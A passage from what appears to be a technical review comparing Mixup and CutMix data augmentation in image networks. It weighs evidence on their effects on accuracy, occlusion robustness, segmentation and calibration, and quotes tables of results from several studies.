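| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.25 ± 0.10 | 96.60 ± 0.09 | 96.53 ± 0.10 |
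| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-BC-190 | 96.26 ± 0.08 | 97.05 ± 0.05 | 96.96 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 75.22 ± 0.20 | 77.44 ± 0.50 | 79.51 ± 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.26 ± 0.25 | 81.09 ± 0.33 | 81.96 ± 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-BC-190 | 81.73 ± 0.30 | 83.23 ± 0.30 | 82.79 ± 0.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PreActResNet-18 | 55.94 ± 0.28 | 55.96 ± 0.41 | 64.08 ± 0.32 |

Both methods beat standard training by more than the variation between runs, except for Mixup on Tiny-ImageNet. Their ranking is less consistent, with CutMix clearly ahead on PreActResNet-18, the smallest network, and Mixup slightly ahead on DenseNet. Park and colleagues found that CutMix beat Mixup by 0.7 to 1.9 points on all five networks they trained on CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 300 epochs and averaged three runs. CutMix improved on standard training by 1.3 to 2.4 points, whereas Mixup's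 effect ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 1.3.

The eight-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet depends on the setup, so it is weaker evidence for pasting than its size suggests. He and colleagues found a gap of two points, with about 63.4% for Mixup and 65.3% for CutMix, before their networks' final period of training on clean images. They set α to 0.5 for Mixup, while Harris and colleagues used 1, so overly strong blending may explain part of the larger gap.

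The gains can also disappear when training includes other strong augmentation. Harris and colleagues trained a very large network, PyramidNet, on CIFAR-10 with an automated augmentation policy. Its test accuracy was 98.31% without mixing, 97.92% with Mixup and 98.24% with CutMix. They give no spread for these figures, so the small losses may be due to chance.

### Ninety epochs or three hundred

Harris and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Standard training reached 77.28% accuracy. Mixup reached 75.89% at α = 1 and 77.23% at α = 0.2, while CutMix reached 76.92% at α = 1 and 76.72% at α = 0.2. Taken alone, these results suggest that neither method helps on a large dataset.

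Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs and got the opposite result, with accuracies of 75.68% for standard training, 77.78% for Mixup and 78.04% for CutMix. They report no spread, and the 0.26-point difference between Mixup and CutMix amounts to about 130 of the 50,000 validation images. The gains of more than two points over standard training are much harder to attribute to chance.

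The two experiments differ in network and batch size as well as length. Yun and colleagues' ResNet-101 results allow a more direct comparison. After 300 epochs, the network reached 79.48% with Mixup and 79.83% with CutMix, more than two points above the best 90-epoch result for either method. Batch size may also matter, because Zhang and colleagues had reached 78.5% using Mixup with batches four times as large as those of Harris and colleagues.

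A likely reason for the reversal is that mixing makes the training data harder to fit. After a short schedule, a network trained on mixtures may still be underfitting, while one trained without mixing has already learned most of what it will learn. Overfitting, which mixing is meant to prevent, becomes a larger problem later in training.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test of this explanation in *MergeMix*. Their method uses a transformer's attention to choose which regions to mix, but they also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with the older methods, for either 200 or 600 epochs. The arrows show the change in accuracy from 200 epochs to 600.

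| Network | Standard | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 64.70 → 66.70 | 69.47 → 73.06 | 75.98 → 79.60 |
| DeiT-Small | 65.81 → 68.50 | 69.98 → 76.35 | 74.21 → 79.54 |
| ViT-Small | 62.64 → 66.32 | 68.67 → 73.57 | 69.67 → 76.66 |
| ViT-Base | 63.33 → 66.47 | 69.66 → 73.90 | 72.18 → 71.94 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the lead over standard training grew with the longer schedule. The exception is CutMix on ViT-Base, which lost a little accuracy and fell behind Mixup. Jin and colleagues don't report the spread of these results, so this could be one poor run. Liu and colleagues found that very long training with Mixup eventually raises the test error.

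### Does distortion cost accuracy on ImageNet?

Harris and colleagues also used their 90-epoch networks to argue that less distortion leads to better accuracy. They tested the networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet trained on ImageNet. A network that differs from an ordinary ResNet should get more of them right, so Harris and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of a distorted function. The network with standard training scored 4.08%. At α = 1, Mixup scored 8.69%, CutMix 6.92% and FMix 7.19%. Networks with lower scores on ImageNet-A tended to do better on ImageNet.

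This argument addresses distortion as a cause, but the evidence is thin. It rests on six mixed-image networks, whose ImageNet-A scores are only loosely related to their ImageNet accuracies. FMix at α = 1, for example, had the second-highest ImageNet-A score and the second-highest ImageNet accuracy. At α = 0.2, CutMix scored higher on ImageNet-A than Mixup, 6.08% to 5.81%, which would make CutMix the more distorting method. A higher score also means that a network recognises more of the difficult photographs, so it is a questionable measure of damage. Underfitting could explain the low ImageNet accuracies without distortion, since the 90-epoch ranking against standard training did not hold in longer training.

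### Vision transformers

Jin and colleagues trained DeiT-Small on ImageNet for 300 epochs and reached 75.66% accuracy without mixing, 77.80% with Mixup and 80.13% with CutMix. Park and colleagues' ResNet-50 had almost exactly the same accuracy without mixing and also gained 2.1 points from Mixup, but it gained only 2.4 points from CutMix, compared with 4.5 for DeiT-Small.

One possible reason is that pasting leaves most of a transformer's patches as unaltered pieces of a real photograph, while blending changes all of them. If so, the result supports the view that distorting small regions matters. But the two experiments used different training recipes, and Jin and colleagues' figures leave some doubt. In their occlusion tests, the Mixup network scores 78.74% on complete images, almost a point more than in the main comparison, which would reduce CutMix's lead over Mixup from 2.3 points to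 1.4.

CutMix also raised accuracy more than Mixup did for CAFormer, which uses attention in only some of its stages. On CIFAR-100, CAFormer's test accuracy was 74.95% without mixing, 81.64% with Mixup and 84.69% with CutMix.

CutMix did worse when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained transformers to distinguish species of birds, models of aircraft and models of cars. For DeiT-Small, the changes from training without mixing were:

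| Task | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | +2.26 | −0.36 |
| Aircraft | +0.93 | −1.92 |
| Cars | +0.96 | +1.60 |

The larger ViT-Base showed the same pattern of gains and losses. The comparison is not quite even, because α was 1 for Mixup and 0.2 for CutMix, though CutMix's weaker mixing would normally be expected to do less harm. Closely related classes often differ in a small detail, such as the colour of a bird's head, and a pasted box can cover that detail while the label hardly changes. Nauen and colleagues' corrected labels made DeiT-Small more accurate on all three kinds of object, which supports this explanation. Because only the labels changed, this result is more direct evidence of distortion as a cause than the losses in the table, which could have several explanations.

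### How much data there is

Harris and colleagues suspected, partly because of their experiments on text, that blending works better when data are scarce and pasting works better when data are plentiful. On the IMDb film reviews, Mixup beat FMix by 1.6 points with a convolutional network and by 0.3 with a recurrent one. On the Yelp dataset, which has about ten times as many reviews, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

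The FMix paper predicted that Mixup would do better with few training examples and FMix with many. Training a PreActResNet-18 on progressively smaller parts of CIFAR-10 gave this result for images. The paper's explanation is that a network can memorise a small dataset more easily, so a method that suppresses the details of individual images is most useful there.

The experiment tests the prediction but not the explanation, because Harris and colleagues did not measure how much detail the networks retained at each dataset size. Dataset size can also affect training in other ways. For example, if the number of epochs stays the same, a network trained on a tenth of the images gets a tenth as many weight updates. They also used FMix to represent pasting, so the dataset size at which CutMix would overtake Mixup is unknown.

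Other results fit the rule only partly. Guo and colleagues found that Mixup slightly raised the error when training on a fifth of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and lowered it on the full datasets. This can fit the rule if scarce data hurt CutMix even more than Mixup. The number of images per class does not seem to be the deciding factor. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many per class as CIFAR-10, yet for two of Harris and colleagues' three networks, CutMix did better relative to Mixup on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The small bird and aircraft datasets favour Mixup, as the rule predicts, but the car dataset is also small and favours CutMix.

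### Alternating blending and pasting

Harris and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all three pairs of Mixup, CutMix and FMix, switching methods from one batch to the next:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixup alone | 95.66 ± 0.11 |
| CutMix alone | 96.00 ± 0.07 |
| FMix alone | 96.14 ± 0.10 |
| FMix and CutMix | 95.85 ± 0.10 |
| CutMix and Mixup | 96.26 ± 0.04 |
| FMix and Mixup | 96.30 ± 0.08 |

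Adding Mixup to either pasting method, CutMix or FMix, improved accuracy, even though Mixup alone gave the lowest accuracy of the three. Combining CutMix and FMix gave lower accuracy than using either alone. In the experiment on dataset size, alternating FMix with Mixup gave the highest accuracy at every size.

If blending and pasting had the same effect in different strengths, alternating them should give an accuracy between those of the two methods alone. The results are also hard to reconcile with Harris and colleagues' view that pasting works by providing more variety, because accuracy fell when boxes and irregular shapes were used together, even though this offers more kinds of mixture than either shape alone. The experiment does not show which difference between blending and pasting produces the benefit. Image distortion is only one possible explanation.

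In larger comparisons, alternation is usually at least as good as CutMix, but the gains vary. Park and colleagues found that alternation beat CutMix by 0.6 to 1.0 points on three of their five CIFAR-100 networks and made almost no difference on the other two. On ImageNet, alternation reached 78.13%, compared with 78.04% for CutMix. The usual DeiT recipe also combines Mixup and CutMix. In Jin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, this combination beat CutMix alone in six of nine settings and tied in one, but on ImageNet it was slightly behind, at 79.80% to 80.13%.

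### Hiding part of the image

If CutMix teaches a network to use every part of an object, the network should cope better when part of the image is missing. Jin and colleagues tested this by hiding an increasing share of each ImageNet picture from DeiT-Small. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Share hidden | Standard | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.46 | 78.74 | 80.16 |
| 50% | 67.94 | 71.85 | 72.92 |
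| 70% | 60.42 | 62.40 | 64.63 |
| 90% | 34.08 | 33.08 | 39.69 |

With 90% of each image hidden, CutMix was 5.6 points more accurate than standard training and 6.6 points more accurate than Mixup. CutMix already led standard training by 4.7 points on complete images, so its lead grew by only 0.9 points. Mixup changed more, falling from above standard training on complete images to 1 point below it. CutMix's extra robustness is much clearer on CIFAR-100. With 70% of each image hidden, DeiT-Tiny kept an accuracy of 54.4% with CutMix, compared with 29.8% with Mixup and 27.8% with standard training.

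Yun and colleagues reported a similar result in the original CutMix paper, where CutMix did almost as well as Cutout. The test images resemble CutMix's training images, in which a rectangle from another picture covers part of the first one. When the rectangle is small, the network still has to give the first picture's class most of the probability. Yun and colleagues found the result interesting because CutMix had not trained on occluded images, but that is true only if an occluded image must contain a blank area.

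*On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, by Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, develops this objection. A patch removes information but also adds straight edges and a uniform area, which a network may mistake for features of a class. The network can then fail because the patch misleads it, even if enough of the object is still visible. In Marcu's test with shuffled patches, CutMix networks were less prone to such errors. Researchers using the usual occlusion test would mistake this advantage for robustness to missing information. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett propose a fairer measure, iOcclusion, and CutMix still beats Mixup on it. The bias therefore does not explain all of CutMix's advantage, but it makes the size of that advantage in ordinary patch tests unreliable.

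Park and colleagues' robustness tests also suggest that familiarity matters. They hid the centre of ImageNet pictures in one test and used the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C in another. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and the accuracies were:

| Training | Centre hidden | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.26% | 42.57% |
| Mixup | 60.34% | 51.73% |
| CutMix | 71.51% | 44.18% |
| HMix | 71.13% | 46.37% |
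| GMix | 62.76% | 45.97% |

Each method does best on the test whose images look more like its own mixtures. CutMix covers part of the picture with a rectangle from another image, which resembles hiding the centre, while Mixup slightly disturbs the whole picture, as noise does. Park and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their theory of slope penalties. Hiding the centre leaves short-range relations intact elsewhere in the image, which should favour CutMix, while noise destroys them, which should favour Mixup.

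The two hybrids help separate these explanations. GMix penalises slopes at nearby pixels more strongly than HMix does, but only HMix pastes a box. When the centre of the image was hidden, HMix did almost as well as CutMix, while GMix did about as well as Mixup. This is consistent with training on pasted boxes being the main cause, but the hybrids also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

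### Real obstacles

A test with natural occlusion avoids artificial patches altogether. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, cut 88,000 pictures of objects in 23 classes out of video frames in which other things, such as fences, leaves or animals, often block the view. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them only on unobstructed objects and tested them at three levels of occlusion. On a subset of 552 test images that they also showed to people, the accuracies for standard training, Mixup and CutMix, in that order, were:

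| Network | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 / 77.2 / 77.2 | 69.0 / 65.8 / 63.6 | 62.0 / 57.6 / 58.2 |
| DeiT-B | 84.2 / 88.0 / 88.6 | 78.3 / 82.1 / 83.2 | 72.3 / 72.3 / 73.4 |
| Swin-B | 91.8 / 94.0 / 92.9 | 82.6 / 83.7 / 81.5 | 74.4 / 77.2 / 75.5 |

CutMix does not make networks more resistant to occlusion here. From the first column to the last, networks trained with CutMix lose at least as much accuracy as those trained without mixing. Each column covers only 184 images, so a difference of one point is about two images. But Kassaw and colleagues also found that Mixup and CutMix had small effects, in no consistent direction, on accuracy across the full test set of 26,400 images.

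The patch tests still have some value, for two reasons. The usual pretraining recipes for DeiT and Swin, another vision transformer, already include Mixup and CutMix, so the networks fine-tuned without mixing may have had some of the benefit. Kassaw and colleagues also compared real occlusion with five artificial kinds, including plain boxes, and all six ranked their 14 models similarly. However, that agreement can be statistically significant just because some architectures are far better than others. It does not show that artificial patches correctly rank two training methods for the same network, and Kassaw and colleagues recommend artificial occlusion mainly for detecting large differences.

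### Segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a network must get the outlines of objects right as well as their classes. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) trained six networks with and without CutMix on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They then added simulated fog to the test images without retraining the networks. They did not test Mixup.

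Their measure of accuracy is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the prediction and the true region share by the number that either one covers, and then averages over the classes. Out of 100, the scores without and with CutMix were:

| Network | Clear images | Densest fog |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-34 | 74.3 → 74.3 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 77.4 → 75.4 | 58.5 → 56.5 |
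| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-152 | 76.2 → 77.4 | 57.3 → 60.5 |
| SegFormer, B0 | 65.8 → 68.8 | 47.0 → 46.7 |
| SegFormer, B3 | 75.9 → 77.1 | 64.1 → 64.2 |
| SegFormer, B5 | 78.8 → 77.3 | 67.5 → 66.7 |

On average, CutMix raised scores by 0.3 points on clear images and did not change them in dense fog. Individual changes ranged from −2.0 to +3.2 points, with no clear relation to the type or size of network. Landgraf and Ulrich attribute the drop in score on the largest SegFormer to an unlucky choice of saved model. They report no repeated runs, so much of the variation may be noise.

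Segmentation could help separate the effect of pasting images from the effect of mixing labels. Each pixel has its own label, so a pasted box can bring the correct labels with it, without any soft labels. If Landgraf and Ulrich moved the labels this way, the small gain would suggest that soft labels account for part of CutMix's benefit in classification. But their paper gives the formula for whole images, which averages the two labels, so it is unclear which version they used.

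## Effects on calibration

Mixup and CutMix usually make a classifier less confident. This narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if the classifier was overconfident, but creates or widens a gap if it was not, so the same method can improve calibration in one study and worsen it in another. In this section, "distortion" means a gap that mixing creates or widens. We report expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, so 0.08 becomes 8.

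### Why soft labels lower confidence

Standard training keeps rewarding confidence after a network has learned its training images. Raising the probability of the correct class from 99% to 99.9% still cuts the loss to a tenth. In *On Mixup Training* (2019), Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues tracked a VGG-16 network as it trained on CIFAR-100. The network was underconfident at first, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy on new images levelled off, and it ended up overconfident.

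With soft labels, the loss on a mixture is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label, so pushing confidence toward 1 no longer reduces the loss. Real images resemble mixtures in which one image dominates, so the network's predictions on them also become somewhat less confident.

Suppose mixing lowers a network's confidence by 10 points on every prediction without changing its accuracy. If the network started with 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, its ECE falls from 10 points to 0. If it started with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, its ECE rises from 0 to 10 points.

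Comparing the ECE with the error rate can sometimes reveal underconfidence, which the ECE alone does not distinguish from overconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so no group of predictions can be overconfident by more than its error rate. If the ECE is higher than the overall error rate, underconfidence must account for at least the difference.

### Early results for Mixup

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on four small-image datasets, and larger networks on ImageNet. On the small images, Mixup generally gave a lower ECE than standard training, and it tended to do better than label smoothing and a direct penalty on confident predictions. On ImageNet, Mixup beat label smoothing with a ResNeXt-101 but not with a ResNet-50.

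The benefit was greatest for α between 0.2 and 0.4. Thulasidasan and colleagues also measured overconfidence, which kept falling as α grew, so the higher ECE at large α came from underconfidence. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) later reported the same dependence on α with a ResNet-34. The table gives the ECE from both studies.

| Study | Network and dataset | Standard | Mixup, smaller α | Mixup, α = 1 |
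|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 1.9 (α = 0.4) | 10.0 |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4.9 | 3.5 (α = 0.5) | 9.1 |
| Bouniot and colleagues | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 2.0 (α = 0.1) | 12.3 |
| Bouniot and colleagues | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 13.0 | 3.1 (α = 0.1) | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, both networks had an error rate of about 4%. Underconfidence therefore accounts for at least 6 points of the ResNet-18's ECE and 8 points of the ResNet-34's. The ResNet-34 was more accurate at α = 1 than at α = 0.1 on both datasets, so tuning α for accuracy alone would have selected the worse-calibrated network.

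Thulasidasan and colleagues also trained for 1,000 epochs to see whether overconfidence would eventually return. The ECE of the Mixup networks showed no upward trend, and their training loss stayed well above zero.

In their last test, they trained a VGG-16 on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and then tested it on random noise and on ImageNet classes absent from its training data. A useful network should be less confident on these than on familiar images. They measured how often a familiar image receives more confidence than an unfamiliar one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For unseen classes, the figure rose from 80.6% with standard training to 83.3% with Mixup. For noise, it rose from 73.3% to 95.9%.

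A standard network with temperature scaling scored only 56.2 and 54.2. That drop is surprisingly large, because dividing every score by the same number usually barely changes how images rank by confidence. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results on ordinary test images because it covers only one network and two kinds of unfamiliar image.

### Mixing images without mixing labels

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether Mixup improves calibration only because its more varied images make memorising harder. They blended images as usual but gave each mixture the one-hot label of the image with more weight, so a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog was labelled "cat". Across several datasets and networks, this did not provide the calibration benefit of full Mixup. They concluded that one-hot labels contribute to overconfidence.

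One-hot labels do not always train a network to be certain. If they are drawn at random in proportion to the mixing weights, the best prediction is the same as with soft labels. In the experiment, however, the image completely determines the label, so a network can drive its loss to zero by predicting that label with certainty, as in standard training.

Bouniot and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for mixing images alone, using a version of Mixup that blends the inputs and keeps one-hot labels. At α = 1, this version lowered the ResNet-34's ECE from 3.7 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.0 to 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was slightly better than full Mixup's at any α they tried, although the difference at α = 0.1 was within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, full Mixup at α = 0.1 did far better, with an ECE of 3.1.

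Blended images can therefore improve calibration somewhat on their own, probably by reducing overfitting. Soft labels lower confidence much further. This helped the very overconfident network on CIFAR-100 but lowered confidence too much on CIFAR-10 unless α was small.

### A theorem about calibration and capacity

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved when Mixup helps in a simple setting. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each image $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers that equals $y\theta^*$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every entry. The classifier estimates the unknown centre $\theta^*$ from $n$ training images and uses the estimate to compute a probability:

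$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad \Pr(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}.$$

The probability would be exactly right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta^*$. The Mixup version computes the same average over mixed images and mixed labels. For large $n$, and with high probability, the theorems state that:

- when $p/n$ lies in a certain range above zero, some Beta distribution for λ gives Mixup a lower ECE than standard training;
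- when $p/n$ is close enough to zero, Mixup has a higher ECE with any fixed Beta distribution;
- when $\theta^*$ is large enough, introducing a little Mixup lowers the ECE, and it does so faster the larger $p/n$ is.

By "high-dimensional," the paper means that $p$ is comparable to $n$. Zhang and colleagues explain the results by arguing that Mixup shrinks $\hat\theta$ and so avoids extreme probabilities. When the classes are balanced, the average label is zero, so the products between different images cancel and Mixup multiplies $\hat\theta$ by the average of $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$. At α = 1 this average is 2/3, which has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 1.5$.

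How much shrinkage the classifier needs depends on how noisy its estimate is. The error in $\hat\theta$ has a squared length of about $\sigma^2 p/n$. It makes $\hat\theta$ longer without pointing it closer to $\theta^*$, so the scores are too extreme by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n}.$$

Suppose $\|\theta^*\| = \sigma$. With twice as many images as dimensions, the factor is 1.5, and Mixup at α = 1 corrects it exactly. Predictions that the standard classifier makes with 90% confidence are right only 81% of the time, and Mixup lowers their confidence to 81%. With a thousand times as many images as dimensions, the factor is almost 1. Predictions made with 90% confidence are then right about 90% of the time, but Mixup still lowers their confidence to 81%.

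In this model, Mixup changes only the length of $\hat\theta$, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling could produce the same shrinkage, with the amount fitted on held-out data instead of set by α. The theorem shows when lower confidence helps, but it is not a reason to prefer Mixup to temperature scaling.

A further theorem covers test images whose class centres have moved from $\theta^*$ to $\theta'$. When $\sigma = 1$, Mixup still improves the ECE if $(\theta'-\theta^*)^\top\theta^*$ is at most $p/(2n)$. Any shift that brings the classes closer together along the original direction meets this condition. Such a shift makes the images harder to classify and the standard classifier more overconfident.

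Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from 10 to 3,000 units per layer and from 1 to 24 hidden layers. At α = 1, Mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks and could raise that of the small ones. This pattern fits the theorem's logic, because larger networks memorise more easily and tend to be more overconfident. Network size is not the same as $p$, however, because $p$ in the theorem is also the number of entries in an image.

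### Where mixtures lie in the last layer

Another account is based on the features in a network's last hidden layer. Late in standard training, the features of each class gather around a single point, and the points for the different classes are equally far apart, a pattern called neural collapse. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined how Mixup changes this arrangement in a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, using three small-image datasets.

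Mixtures of two images from the same class still gathered at the point for that class. Mixtures of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even mixtures near the middle. After standard training, mixtures were scattered between the class points. When squared error replaced cross-entropy as the loss, each mixture fell on the straight line between its two classes.

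Fisher and colleagues use the channels to explain calibration. They expect some test images to behave like slightly disturbed versions of training mixtures. As λ approaches one half, a mixture's features move towards the middle of a channel and the network becomes less confident. A small disturbance also becomes more likely to push the features across the boundary and cause an error, so accuracy falls along with confidence.

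Confidence and accuracy can fall together by different amounts, and good calibration requires them to match. Fisher and colleagues saw these channels at α = 1, the setting at which the ResNets above were badly underconfident on CIFAR-10. The arrangement can explain why confidence helps predict the risk of error, but it doesn't show whether the level of confidence is right.

They support the picture with a theorem that assumes training can set the features freely and the class weights are equally spaced. Under these assumptions, the best features for a same-class mixture do not depend on λ, while those for a mixture of two classes combine the weights of both classes in proportions that depend on λ. For three classes, the theorem predicts a hexagon. Real networks often stretched the channels beyond the hexagon, which barely raises the loss. They came closer to it when the class weights stayed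 fixed throughout training.

### Ensembles become too cautious

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. If one network gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 40%, the ensemble gives it 65%. Disagreement therefore lowers confidence, which corrects the overconfidence of individual networks. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, asked whether Mixup would improve ensembles further.

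The experiments used wide ResNets and Mixup with α = 1. The deep ensembles consist of four separately trained networks, and the BatchEnsembles consist of four networks that share most of their weights. The arrows show the change from training without Mixup to training with it.

| Ensemble | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.7 → 97.1 | 0.8 → 6.2 | 9.8 → 8.0 |
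| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 82.7 → 83.9 | 2.1 → 9.4 | 13.8 → 8.9 |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.2 → 97.0 | 1.8 → 6.4 | 12.9 → 9.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 81.9 → 83.1 | 2.8 → 9.7 | 19.1 → 8.8 |

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Mixup improved accuracy every time but made calibration on ordinary test images much worse. When they plotted accuracy minus confidence, only the models trained with Mixup were underconfident. A single network trained with Mixup was underconfident, and ensembling made this worse. Strong label smoothing also damaged the calibration of ensembles, which suggests that the soft labels, not the blended images, cause the problem. On ImageNet the harm almost disappeared, with Mixup raising the ECE of a BatchEnsemble only from 2.0 to 2.1.

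The effect reversed on corrupted images. Accuracy falls faster than confidence on such images, so the ensembles without Mixup were overconfident, and the lower confidence from Mixup helped. Bouniot and colleagues found the same for single ResNet-101 networks, where Mixup cut the ECE on corrupted images from 21.8 to 14.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 32.0 to 17.7 for CIFAR-100. These results are consistent with the harm that Carratino and colleagues' test-time correction did on corrupted photographs.

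### After temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can correct a network's general overconfidence or underconfidence after training by fitting a single number on held-out data. Comparing networks before such a correction may therefore credit Mixup with an improvement that temperature scaling would achieve equally well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, found that Mixup usually makes a network less "calibratable" than standard training does, meaning that its confidence is less accurate after a correction such as temperature scaling.

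Bouniot and colleagues' results for a ResNet-101 agree. The arrows show the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.30 → 0.58 | 14.33 → 1.82 | 4.03 → 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20 → 1.47 | 5.77 → 2.58 | 5.49 → 1.93 |

Before temperature scaling, Mixup had a lower ECE than standard training on both CIFAR datasets. After scaling, standard training had the lower ECE on all three datasets, by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 points. These differences are small compared with the 2.4 to 12.5 points by which scaling reduced the standard network's ECE. Mixup was more accurate than standard training by 0.8 to 3.2 points.

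A single temperature cannot correct both underconfidence on some images and overconfidence on others. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time on two kinds of image but has 70% confidence on one and 90% on the other. Raising its confidence improves calibration on the first kind and worsens it on the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Mixup could leave such errors if it lowers confidence more on some images than others, for instance because some classes blend into more convincing mixtures. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the confidence penalty that comes with soft labels.

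### Whether overlapping classes explain the disagreement

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. It studies overlapping classes, where some images are equally likely to belong to either of two classes. The right prediction for such an image is 50% for each.

If standard training produces a network that fits every training image confidently, gives all the wrong classes similar scores and barely changes its output near a training image, then the network will be nearly certain of one class where two classes overlap, but right only half the time. Temperature scaling can lower its confidence, but it spreads the freed probability over all the other classes instead of giving it to the one plausible alternative.

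With 100 classes, the best temperature in the overlap gives the favoured class 50% and each of the others about 0.5%. The average loss is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the correct prediction and 4.61 for equal probabilities across all classes. The excess over the correct prediction's loss grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, in line with the theorem. A real network would do better if it scored the plausible alternative above the other wrong classes.

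In this example the ECE is zero, because the network gives its predicted class a probability of 50% and is right half the time. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem concerns the probabilities of all classes, while the ECE uses only that of the predicted class, so the theorem is compatible with the ECE results of Wang and Bouniot.

They prove that Mixup can keep the error below a constant that does not grow with the number of classes. In general, the proof applies to a variant that mixes one more image than each image has pixel values, which would be 3,073 images at a time for CIFAR-10. The variant also mixes only images that lie close together. They conjecture that mixing pairs is enough for real neural networks.

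Their experiments do report the ECE, and those results show a real disagreement. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks and created overlap by pairing the classes and switching a share of the training labels to the partner class. Each entry gives the ECE for standard training with temperature scaling, then for Mixup without it.

| Dataset | No labels switched | 25% switched | 50% switched |
|---|---|---|---|
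| CIFAR-10 | 22.6 / 7.1 | 35.4 / 10.6 | 55.4 / 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.7 / 8.1 | 48.9 / 6.3 | 58.5 / 6.5 |
| SVHN | 7.0 / 9.2 | 20.7 / 8.9 | 48.0 / 13.1 |

Switching labels widened Mixup's advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and created one on SVHN, as the theory about overlap predicts. But Mixup was already far ahead on both CIFAR datasets even without switched labels. Bouniot and colleagues used the same two datasets without added label noise and found standard training ahead after scaling. So overlap affects the size of the difference but cannot explain why the two studies disagree.

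Differences in training are a better explanation. Chidambaram and Ge used no ordinary augmentation or weight penalty, because their theory concerns networks that fit the training data completely. Standard training on CIFAR-10 gave them an ECE of 23.2 before temperature scaling, compared with 4.3 for Bouniot and colleagues' network. Chidambaram and Ge say temperature scaling helped less than in earlier work because they left out this regularisation.

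Their fitted temperatures also look far from optimal. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels switched, the average loss after scaling was 5.95. A very high temperature makes all ten classes equally likely and gives a loss of 2.30, so a much better temperature existed. In all nine settings, scaling reduced the standard network's loss by about 9%. When confident mistakes make up most of the loss, dividing the scores by $T$ divides the loss by roughly $T$, so these reductions imply a temperature near 1.1 every time. Nine such different settings are unlikely to share one best temperature, so the fitting may have stopped too early.

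The test on artificial data shows the same problem. For two nearly indistinguishable bell-shaped classes, the loss was 4.30 for standard training with temperature scaling and 0.82 for Mixup. Predicting 50% every time would give 0.69. The experiments are good evidence that Mixup reduces overconfidence in a network that has memorised noisy labels, but weak evidence that it works better than well-fitted temperature scaling. A fairer test would add label noise to networks trained with the usual augmentation and weight penalty.

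### Interpolation compared with pasting

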